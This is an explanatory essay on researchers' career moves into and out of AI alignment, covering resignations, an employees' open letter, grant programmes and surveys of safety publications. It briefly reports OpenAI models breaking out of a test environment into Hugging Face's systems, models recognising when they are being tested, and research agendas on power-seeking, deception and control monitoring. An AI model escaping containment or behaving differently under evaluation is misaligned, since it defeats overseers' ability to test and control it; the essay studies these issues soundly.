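Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Leike resigned in May 2024. The Decoder reports that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for crucial work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team into its wider research effort.

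Leike joined Anthropic later that month. The Verge quotes his plans to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three are about supervising or studying AI systems that people can't easily check by themselves, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose. He gave up a team, and probably some unvested shares, to keep working on the same problem. This suggests that he cared more about the problem than about the employer. But his reason for joining OpenAI explains only why he chose that company for alignment research, a subject he had already taken up for some earlier reason.

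Andrea Vallone followed him to Anthropic in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. Families of people who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots had filed lawsuits, and the US Senate had held hearings on the issue.

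It is unclear whether Vallone moved into alignment or was already working on it. Her team may have had to decide what a model should tell a distressed user, which is policy, and also get the model to do it reliably, which is alignment. The Decoder does not report her motive, and without a statement from her, any explanation is a guess. She now reports to Leike, and their time at OpenAI probably overlapped by more than a year, so he may have influenced her choice, as colleagues influenced Trager and Grosse. The lawsuits might also have made her old job harder or persuaded her that the work was urgent.

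Two resignations in 2026 had less to do with alignment as a research problem. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February. He wrote in his farewell post that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself as well as in the organisation (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). Alex Turner, Irpan's co-author, who writes as turntrout, said he had resigned from Google DeepMind because it sold AI to the military without restrictions against autonomous killing or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent this.

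People who resign are choosing between two employers, or between a job and no job, after they have already chosen a field. Their reasons for leaving can show which conditions they refuse to accept, but show much less about what first attracted them to the field. Google's military contracts clearly don't explain why Turner took up alignment. Leike's resignation is easier to misread because he left over safety and also works on safety, but his complaint concerned one company's priorities in 2024. A researcher who took up alignment out of pure curiosity could have made the same complaint, since they would need computing power too.

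Joe Benton, who worked with Duvenaud on Anthropic's sabotage evaluations, left the company for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The move probably cost him money, since a non-profit has no shares to offer. But because Benton was already doing alignment research at Anthropic, his decision is evidence about where he wanted to do this research, and perhaps about how much he valued independence from the companies whose models he tests.

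### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He was worried enough to consider moving into alignment, so his reasons for not moving are relevant here.

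#### The shares he gave up

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his first shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. Axios contrasted him with other researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public, so this estimate assumes that $200,000 of shares would have vested after six months and that leaving did 5 points of good over four years, as in the economic model. A two-month delay would then have reduced the good he did by about 0.2 points. Ignoring his salary, he would have had to value doing good at about $960,000 a point to leave when he did, more than four times the tipping weight of the invented company researcher who left for a non-profit.

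The calculation leaves out the credibility he gained by leaving early. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. If he had waited for the shares, readers could have dismissed him as another rich former employee. He may therefore have given them up partly to be taken seriously. That would still suggest that he cared about the warning, though someone who enjoyed attention might have done the same.

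His remaining OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to afford to leave, but they also gave him a financial reason to keep quiet, because the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value.

#### Why he didn't transfer to an alignment team

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the company would do under pressure. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor, and the combination of this problem with the pressure to win was his breaking point. He told Axios that models now regularly recognise when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

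A pretraining researcher with these worries could have asked to join Anthropic's alignment team, but Coxon objected to the plan that such a team would serve. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he argued that anyone who tries to rush alignment during a race should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He was fairly optimistic about one such option, an agreement between American companies to control the pace of development, and he urged other researchers at these companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

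Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He nevertheless stayed at Anthropic, which he said was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

The two men worked for the same company and both took the risk very seriously, so neither sector nor level of fear obviously explains why one left and the other stayed. They seem to have disagreed about whether working inside a company that is racing does more good than harm. Coxon thought fear of OpenAI and China could become "excessive paranoia" and help justify pressing ahead. Someone who thinks those fears are reasonable has a much stronger case for staying. In the economic model, this disagreement would change how much good each man expects an alignment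 job to do, but not how much weight he puts on doing good.

Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. This is only one man's impression, but if he is right, an average for "industry" hides a large difference in beliefs between employers, as an average for academia would hide the differences between universities in Gates's interviews.

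### First moves and changes of employer

The table uses the same five questions as the one for professors and students. Only the first two rows show first moves into alignment or AI safety, and Vallone is a borderline case.

| Person and move | Stated motive | Constraint | Trigger | Destination | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan, 2024, first move | Partly curiosity | Free time | None named | AI safety at Google | Standing and skills in robotics |
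| Schulman, by mid-2024, first clear move | None found for this step | None named | Probably Leike's departure | Head of alignment science at OpenAI | Little that is known |
| Schulman, August 2024 | More focus on alignment, hands-on work | None; he denied a lack of support | None named | Anthropic | His position at OpenAI |
| Schulman, early 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Murati's start-up | Probably his Anthropic shares |
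| Carlini, 2025 | Influence on frontier models, open publication | Publication review | Harder approvals after the Brain merger | Anthropic, for a year at first | A long-held job at Google |
| Leike, 2024 | Safety as a higher priority | Computing power | Breaking point with OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic | His team, probably some shares |
| Vallone, 2026 | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's alignment team | Her research team |
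| Benton | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | METR | Probably pay and shares |
| Coxon, 2026 | Fear of a race to superintelligence | Unvested shares | Models harder to monitor, pressure to win | Outside the industry | All his Anthropic shares |

The two first moves into alignment happened inside a company and probably cost little money, and the professors' first steps probably cost little too. Most of the financial sacrifices were made by people who already worked on safety, or by Coxon, who chose not to work on it. Looking only at the dramatic resignations would therefore exaggerate what industry researchers give up to enter alignment.

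### The employees' letter

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers and other AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. It followed the news that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

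The first day's list of names, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 are from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison reports that the total reached 1,324 within a few days. Schulman, Leike, Irpan and Coxon signed on the first day.

By comparison, only a few company researchers have publicly described a first move into alignment. Some of this gap must be due to unreported transfers. Many of the signatories also already worked on alignment or other kinds of safety, and some, including a recruiter and an account executive, were not researchers, so the signatories cannot all be counted as people who were concerned but had not moved.

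Still, many signatories build or sell the systems they want governments to be able to slow down. At least five said they worked on pretraining at OpenAI. One of them, David Clyde, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near term. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

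#### What a signature cost

Signing was a much smaller step than resigning or changing fields. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so junior staff could sign without defying their bosses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 people, or 24% of the first day's signatories, did not give their names. Some may have feared for their careers and others just disliked publicity.

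The people who signed the letter also differed in what they wanted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One Anthropic employee commented that the current pace was not yet dangerous. A robotics researcher at OpenAI supported the letter but also wanted the United States to keep its lead. A signature therefore shows that someone wanted the option of a slowdown, which is a weaker position than Clyde's fear or Coxon's resignation.

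The letter is a rough check on Coxon's impression of his two employers. The first day's signatures equalled about 10% of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employees who reportedly held shares when the company listed, and about 8% of the roughly 4,000 employees covered by Fore's average for OpenAI. The staff numbers come from different dates, so a difference this small doesn't mean much. Coxon also described a difference in how deeply people felt the risk, which signature counts would miss because signing takes little effort.

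#### The events behind their concern

Krueger told Nolan he guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with several causes. The 70 comments left on the first day support this. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote that progress surprised her every few months even though she kept updating her predictions. Matthew Rahtz had evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years and still found the recent pace shocking. Alex Cloud, at Anthropic, had stopped writing code within a year because Claude now ran experiments for him.

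These experiences differ from the single shock Bengio described after ChatGPT. Company staff seem more likely than academics to have their expectations proved wrong repeatedly in their own work. But Duvenaud expected rapid progress while he was still a professor, and academics can use coding assistants too. Only employees of AI companies could sign the letter, so it includes no professors whose reactions could be compared with theirs.

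Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google was one of the few commenters to explain their choice of career. He wrote that he had devoted his career to alignment and the safety of highly capable AI because he believed such AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". He stated this motive directly, but in support of a public appeal.

#### Why concerned staff may not choose alignment

Several commenters described the danger as a coordination problem. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that no one could slow down unless everyone did. Someone who believes this may see little point in joining an alignment team, since one more researcher would not end the race. Krueger reached a similar conclusion as a professor and put his time into a campaign.

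Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and would eventually face problems they needed more time to solve. He was asking for time rather than more colleagues, so a frightened pretraining researcher who read his comment could reasonably decide that adding a signature would do more good than joining his team.

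## What grants, computing power, equity and vacancies have changed

Since 2023, funders have offered academics tens of millions of dollars for alignment research. In that time, AI companies have opened and closed alignment teams and changed the rules for how staff earn shares. If constraints keep researchers out of alignment, loosening them should bring people in. Public records show fairly well how much money funders offered and how many people applied, but much less about how many people changed what they work on, especially at companies.

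### Three calls for academics

OpenAI opened its Superalignment Fast Grants in 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline and said it wanted researchers "excited to work on alignment for the first time". A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a forum post, wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, so the programme may be weaker evidence of OpenAI's own spending than its name suggests.

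Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety work in 2015. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas and encouraged people who had "barely thought about them" to apply. The support on offer ranged from credits for querying AI models to start-up money for a new professor's laboratory.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. Its notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, also welcomed people just beginning to explore alignment.

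| | Fast Grants | Open Philanthropy's call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million | About $40 million planned | £27 million |
| Size of a grant | $100,000 to $2 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | 2,700 | Unknown | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | 50 | Unknown | 60 |
| Share funded | 1.9% | Unknown | About 7% |

The number of Fast Grants applications comes from *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems*, published by the University of Virginia, a recipient's employer, rather than by OpenAI. But it is consistent with the acceptance rate of below 2% given in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). The Alignment Project's figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

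The drop from 2,700 applications to about 800 does not mean that interest in alignment fell, because the two programmes had different eligibility rules. OpenAI accepted individual researchers, while the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to be based at a university, non-profit or company. The work involved in applying also affects how many people apply. Open Philanthropy initially asked for only 300 words, welcomed several submissions from the same person, and told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. A large response would have shown that many people were curious about the money, but not that they were ready to change fields.

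### How many recipients were new to alignment

The three funders did not say in their announcements how many recipients were new to alignment. The individual awards that funders and universities have described went to a mix of newcomers and people already working in the field.

The AI Security Institute highlighted three of its 60 projects to show their range. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, received money for the AI system it was founded to build. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. They may well be new to alignment, but they are economists, not machine learning researchers.

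Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will use a new grant to test, at a larger scale, a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Open Philanthropy had funded Ganguli's work on interpretability, and Roger Grosse's, in an earlier $15.7 million round of grants. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method, so whether the project counts as a move into alignment depends on why she and her colleague developed it, as well as on what they do with it now.

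The Fast Grants raise the same difficulty. Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, received $200,000, which is the average if OpenAI divided $10 million among 50 projects. Part of his project is about how AI can learn from data with incomplete or inconsistent labels. Machine learning researchers have worked on noisy labels for years, and most of them did not call it alignment. But OpenAI was asking whether a very capable model can learn the right behaviour from less capable supervisors, which is a closely related question. One would have to compare the project with Meng's earlier papers to tell whether he had changed problems.

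At Oxford, Professor Philip Torr, whose group already worked on AI safety, applied for the grant and led the project, but the proposal centred on the research agenda of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student. The grant pays for Venhoff to spend his doctorate on alignment, though he had evidently chosen the subject before the award. Funders who counted only lead professors would see the award only as more money for an established group.

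Grants of this size probably suit people whose work is already close to alignment. Myers estimated that a medical scientist would need $4 million to change 30% of their research. The average Fast Grant was about a twentieth of that, although redirecting a machine learning group costs less than redirecting a biology laboratory. Five of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's list were in adversarial machine learning, so someone with a background in robustness could apply without learning a new subject.

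Some programmes hardly reach newcomers. The non-profit FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has too few staff to assess open applications. A professor whom nobody in the field knows is unlikely to be nominated.

#### How long the money lasts

A professor who wants to redirect a laboratory towards alignment needs to know whether there will be money after the first grant. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

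Someone who spent the spring finding collaborators for the second round may have gone back to their old topic. Those who won grants may not stay long either, if they resemble the medical researchers in Myers's study, who had largely returned to their old topics after four or five years. The institute also generally pays its grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. This is easier for a large university than for a small non-profit founded by someone who has just left a company.

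### Computing power and access to models

Most of these programmes include help with computing. The academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey typically had four GPUs for days at a time. OpenAI's one-year fellowship for graduate students was worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, $75,000 would keep four GPUs running continuously for about 13 months.

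In the economic model's invented example, the student would take up alignment if they valued each point of good at $16,000 or more. An extra $75,000 of computing power would lower that threshold to $1,000, even before counting the stipend. So we would learn very little about how much a student cares about alignment if they accepted a fellowship with that much computing power, because someone who mainly wanted GPUs would accept it too.

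Research funding does not always include the access that some experiments require. OpenAI announced another safety fellowship in April 2026, offering a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors from the company and credits for using its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can query models as much as their credits allow, but they could not repeat the sabotage tests that Duvenaud's team ran at Anthropic with unlocked versions of Claude.

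Charities and companies sometimes jointly support an academic. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois computing power from the Center for AI Safety and model access from OpenAI, according to the university's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. His project, which is related to his earlier work on cybersecurity, measures how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks. This is AI safety research but not alignment. His colleague Bo Li will study how much access to a model outsiders need for different kinds of tests. If Li finds that some tests need internal access, more credits will not let academics run them.

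Funders have generally offered professors computing power along with money, advice and a list of approved subjects, which makes it hard to say which part mattered. No funder seems to have offered computing power alone and then checked whether professors changed topic.

### Coefficient Giving's larger budgets

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 total covers more than 200 grants, including some to non-profits, so only part of it came from the call for proposals.

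Berger's reason for the increase in funding would have drawn researchers into the field even without the money. He writes that by early 2025, better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising things to try. Krueger gives a similar explanation for why researchers changed their minds about alignment. The timing alone therefore can't show whether a professor who started an alignment project in 2025 did so for the grant or because there was finally a good experiment to run.

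The number of awards also depends on how many grantmakers the funder employs. Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2025 job advertisement that its technical safety team had only three and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals (*Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*). Hiring a fourth could increase the number of funded academics even if no more of them wanted to work on alignment.

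By 2026 the sums were much larger. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. This category is broader than Berger's, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. The funder also now requires fewer people to approve a typical grant, and it approved one grant 12 days after the first conversation. That grant gave Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is an unusually direct attempt to persuade people to change fields, but it is too new to have results.

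Some of the new money is meant for company researchers. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier developers could do more good by starting their own projects, and has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. It also encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries.

In the economic model, a non-profit that matched the company researcher's salary would lower that researcher's tipping weight from $210,000 to $130,000 a point. The weight would still be higher than the professor's, because the non-profit could not replace $600,000 of unvested shares. Berger says his own organisation has the same problem. Some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies, and they think those jobs do about as much good. Those who choose the company would still be working on safety, and may have chosen it for the money or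 for access to its models.

### Where MATS alumni go

The organisation now called Coefficient Giving first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger repeats this figure in his letter, where he also discloses that his wife works at MATS.

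The figure covers all of AI safety and security, so the share in alignment can be no higher. It also combines people who came from doctoral programmes and from companies. If most alumni had been students, and nearly all of those stayed in the field while half the former engineers went back to their old work, the overall figure could still be over 80%.

Alumni also move between sectors. Berger says they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Like Krakovna, a doctoral student who goes from MATS to Anthropic would now count as an industry researcher despite having started at a university.

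The 80% also does not show how many people MATS brought into the field. MATS rejects about 19 in 20 applicants, so it can choose the most skilled and committed, many of whom would have found work in AI safety without it. The best comparison would be with applicants who only just missed a place. If 60% of them also ended up in the field, MATS would be responsible for about 20 percentage points of its 80%. That would still be a large effect, and MATS might also help its alumni do better research or start it sooner.

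### OpenAI's Superalignment team

When OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, it also appealed to machine learning researchers to join even if they had never worked on alignment. Under the economic model, this should have made it easier for people inside and outside the company to move into the field. An engineer on a capabilities team could transfer without losing shares and, if the company kept its promise, without losing access to GPUs.

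Leike said, however, that the promised computing power was hard to get. The invented company researcher would have to value doing good at about $33,000 a point to accept a transfer that reduced access by 2 points, worth $40,000, compared with $20,000 a point if access stayed the same. The loss would matter more to someone whose experiments need many chips. It would also matter to people who had already joined, because they had chosen the team partly because of the promise.

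The Fast Grants outlasted the team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. Leike contributed to the grants' announcement, but he had been at Anthropic for about half a year when Oxford publicised its award in November 2024.

It is unclear how many researchers joined the team from outside alignment, or what most of its members did afterwards. OpenAI merged the team's work into its wider research, so some members may have gone back to other topics without changing employer. Outsiders would notice that Leike left the company, though he kept working on alignment, but not that these members had changed topics. If so, news reports would overstate how many people leave a company when it closes an alignment team and understate how many stop working on alignment.

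### Shares and stock-market listings

A rising share price makes it more expensive to leave before shares vest. If the price doubled, the invented researcher's unvested shares would be worth $1.2 million, and the tipping weight for leaving would rise from $210,000 to $330,000 a point. A colleague whose shares have all vested can leave without losing any. Once the shares can be traded, this colleague can also sell some and live on the proceeds, so a smaller salary at a non-profit matters less. A listing could therefore make leaving harder for newer staff and easier for longer-serving staff.

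Equity can also attract people. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the architecture behind most language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving it for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, both companies' forthcoming stock market listings gave them an advantage, because their shares might rise more than those of companies that were already public. Axios also lists other factors, including computing power, each company's chance of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. The article doesn't give either man's own reasons, and it describes moves between companies, not moves into alignment.

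Equity makes it harder to study why researchers move to Anthropic. A researcher who joins its alignment team may like its approach to safety, but will also receive shares. If applications rose just before a stock market listing, nobody could tell from the numbers whether the safety approach or the shares had attracted the applicants.

Employees usually have to wait several months after a stock market listing before they can sell their shares, so it is too early to count how many have left either company to work on alignment. There is no public count for earlier share sales either. OpenAI has let its staff sell billions of dollars of shares, and some of the sellers may have moved to non-profits, but they had no reason to announce that the sale let them afford the move.

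A better test would be OpenAI's decision in 2025 to drop the wait before new employees' first shares vest. Someone with access to staff records could check whether first-year departures to alignment non-profits became more common after the change. They would need to compare OpenAI with a similar company that kept its waiting period, because other things changed in 2025, including how much money non-profits could offer. But very few people leave for an alignment non-profit in their first year, so even a large effect might be hard to detect.

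Company shares could eventually affect academics too. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring a wave of new philanthropy and is expanding partly to prepare for it. If employees who stay at AI companies give some of their gains to alignment research, rising share prices would pay for professors to move into the field, while also keeping some company researchers where they are.

### When managers decide

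In August 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some of them may have been glad to go, but management made the decision, so the transfer is evidence of the company's priorities and not of the engineers' motives. It was also not a move into alignment, because protecting a model's parameters from theft or keeping a service running makes AI safer in some respects but does not involve studying whether the model pursues the right goals.

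A survey that asked Anthropic's staff whether they had moved into "safety-related work" that year might count all 150 of them. That would exceed the number of projects funded by the Fast Grants and the Alignment Project combined. Someone comparing the two sectors could then wrongly conclude that concern about AI had grown faster in industry than in academia.

Company managers can move staff onto alignment, but a head of department can rarely order an existing professor to take it up, and can only hire a new one who already works on it. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to announce its first awards, and the research came after that. Even if professors and company staff became worried at the same time, company staff could start new work sooner because their managers had moved them.

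### What a rise in applicants can hide

Suppose a fund doubles its grants and applications rise from 400 to 800 the next year. The total would be the same whether all the extra applications came from researchers who had never considered alignment before, or only 100 came from researchers who changed their plans because of the grants, while 150 described old robustness projects in new words and 150 were for alignment projects that would have started anyway with other money.

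Reading applicants' earlier papers would help to identify the first 150. A project that uses the same methods on the same problem as those papers is probably relabelled, although a small change of problem can be a genuine first step. Applicants who would have moved anyway are much harder to identify, because their projects really are new. The AI Security Institute tries to exclude them from a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, by asking for research that would not happen without its money. But every applicant has a good reason to say this about their project, and some may not know whether it is true.

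A comparison group would work better, and the Alignment Project has created a promising one. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving about 40 teams that wrote full proposals but did not get a grant. In a few years, someone could check how many teams in each group were still working on alignment. If, hypothetically, 45 of the 60 funded teams (75%) and 24 of the 40 others (60%) were, the grants would account for only about nine of the 45 funded teams still in alignment.

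The institute presumably funded the proposals it thought best, so the fairest comparison would be between teams just above and just below the cut. Some unfunded teams may have found money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less effective than they were. Every shortlisted team also spent four weeks developing its proposal with one of the institute's research sponsors. If most newcomers lack a good first project, as Gates's interviews suggest, that help may have moved some people into alignment whether or not they got a grant. Comparing the 60 with the 40 would miss this effect, so a study would also need to follow teams that narrowly failed to make the shortlist.

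For company researchers, the closest equivalent is people who applied for a job on an alignment team and came second. If they transferred or left to work on alignment within the next year or two anyway, they did not need the vacancy to make the move. If most stayed in their old jobs, the shortage of places was probably holding them back. Companies know who these people are but have little reason to publish what happened to them.

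Comparing the two sectors directly would require making both the same offer. The Alignment Project came close, since both universities and for-profit companies could apply. Breaking down its 800 applications by employer and earlier research would show who responded, but it would leave out company researchers who wanted to move and whose employers would not let them apply.

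## What each group works on after moving

Published papers are the best record of what alignment researchers work on, but most counts combine universities with companies, and no count separates people who moved into the field from people who started there. In the one large count that compares the sectors, companies concentrate on aligning and testing models, and only academics still study bias.

### What frontier developers publish

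Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, a broader subject than alignment. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by going through the companies' websites and searching a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

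The table lists their 11 categories, with an example of each and roughly what a typical project needs. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and queries are questions sent to it.

| Agenda | Example | What it needs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers | Weights, training runs, raters | 31 |
| Interpretability | Finding where a model represents deception | Weights, modest computing power | 19 |
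| Robustness | Testing whether odd wording gets past a model's refusals | Queries for attacks, training runs for defences | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing whether a model can copy itself to a new server | The newest models, engineers, sometimes other specialists | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measuring how often a model grabs power in a simulated world | Queries, a simulation | 3 |
| Honesty | Detecting lies from a model's answers to follow-up questions | Queries, sometimes weights | 3 |
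| Safety by design | Proving that a system stays below a set level of risk | Mostly time and mathematics | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons | Weights, short training runs | 2 |
| Model organisms | Training a small model to deceive, then trying to cure it | Weights, training runs | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Testing whether AI sellers collude to raise prices | Queries to many copies, a simulation | 0 |
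| Control | Using a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger one's code | Queries to two models, engineers | 0 |

In the most common kind of human feedback research, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This works badly when people can't judge the answers, such as when a program is too long to check. Some researchers therefore have two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Others test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A university group can try these methods on a small open-weight model with a few GPUs, but usually only a developer can test whether they work on a frontier model.

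Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability might suit universities particularly well, because it doesn't require the largest models and readily produces papers. In an example they describe, researchers found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that correspond to ideas such as deception and unsafe code, then changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns.

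Safety by design includes agent foundations, where researchers try to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely enough to reason about them mathematically. One problem that a professor could work on without GPUs is how to design an agent that respects limits instead of pursuing its goal as efficiently as possible.

#### What companies gain from each agenda

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each agenda would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback makes models much more helpful to customers, so companies have a good commercial reason to study it. They have less reason to study power-seeking, since a model that never acquires resources or pursues a goal persistently might be worse at, say, managing a supply chain.

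Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting three agendas: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Model organisms research, such as deliberately training a deceptive model, may alarm the public and encourage regulation. If a similar fault later causes an accident, the research could also help to prove in court that the company knew of the danger. When systems from several companies interact badly, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single company has much incentive to prevent such failures. Safety by design is unlikely to improve a product soon.

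Interpretability fits this analysis less well. It was the second-largest category, even though customers hardly notice progress in it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Good papers may still help with hiring. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the category's size might reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which produced 12 of the 17 papers. They gave the total as 19 elsewhere, so the count of 12 may date from before they corrected a fault in their search.

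The review otherwise left out the values of employees and leaders. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear which research agendas a person with that aim would choose. The review is therefore much more informative about what companies have reason to fund than about what their researchers want.

The low counts may understate how much safety research companies do. Companies may keep safety research secret because it makes their models more capable or because publishing it would help attackers, which is especially likely for robustness. The search also missed some relevant published work. It left out Google DeepMind's Melting Pot 2.0, a set of tests of cooperation between AI agents, because the title contained none of the search terms, so the count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low.

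### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers from both sectors over a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025. It compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. Its definition of safety included reliability and harm from products already in use. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, helped select and classify the papers.

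The companies published 383 safety papers and the universities published 795. Safety made up about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI and about 12% of the universities', so the universities' total is larger mostly because they published more on generative AI overall.

Company researchers increasingly worked on alignment and on testing models before release. They gradually stopped studying bias, meaning systematic and unjustified differences in how a model treats people, until only academics still studied it. Both sectors largely ignored some risks that appear once people use a model. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

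These six universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, so professors elsewhere may work on quite different problems. The two sectors also influence each other. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were each cited far more for their safety work than any of the six universities, which suggests that many academics build on methods and questions from companies.

### What conferences and journals publish

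Much of the older peer-reviewed research on AI safety had little to do with alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, selected from 2,783 found through a search of two research databases in November 2023 and the citations of 11 influential papers. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as how to stop a classifier from failing on corrupted images. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system would let people correct it.

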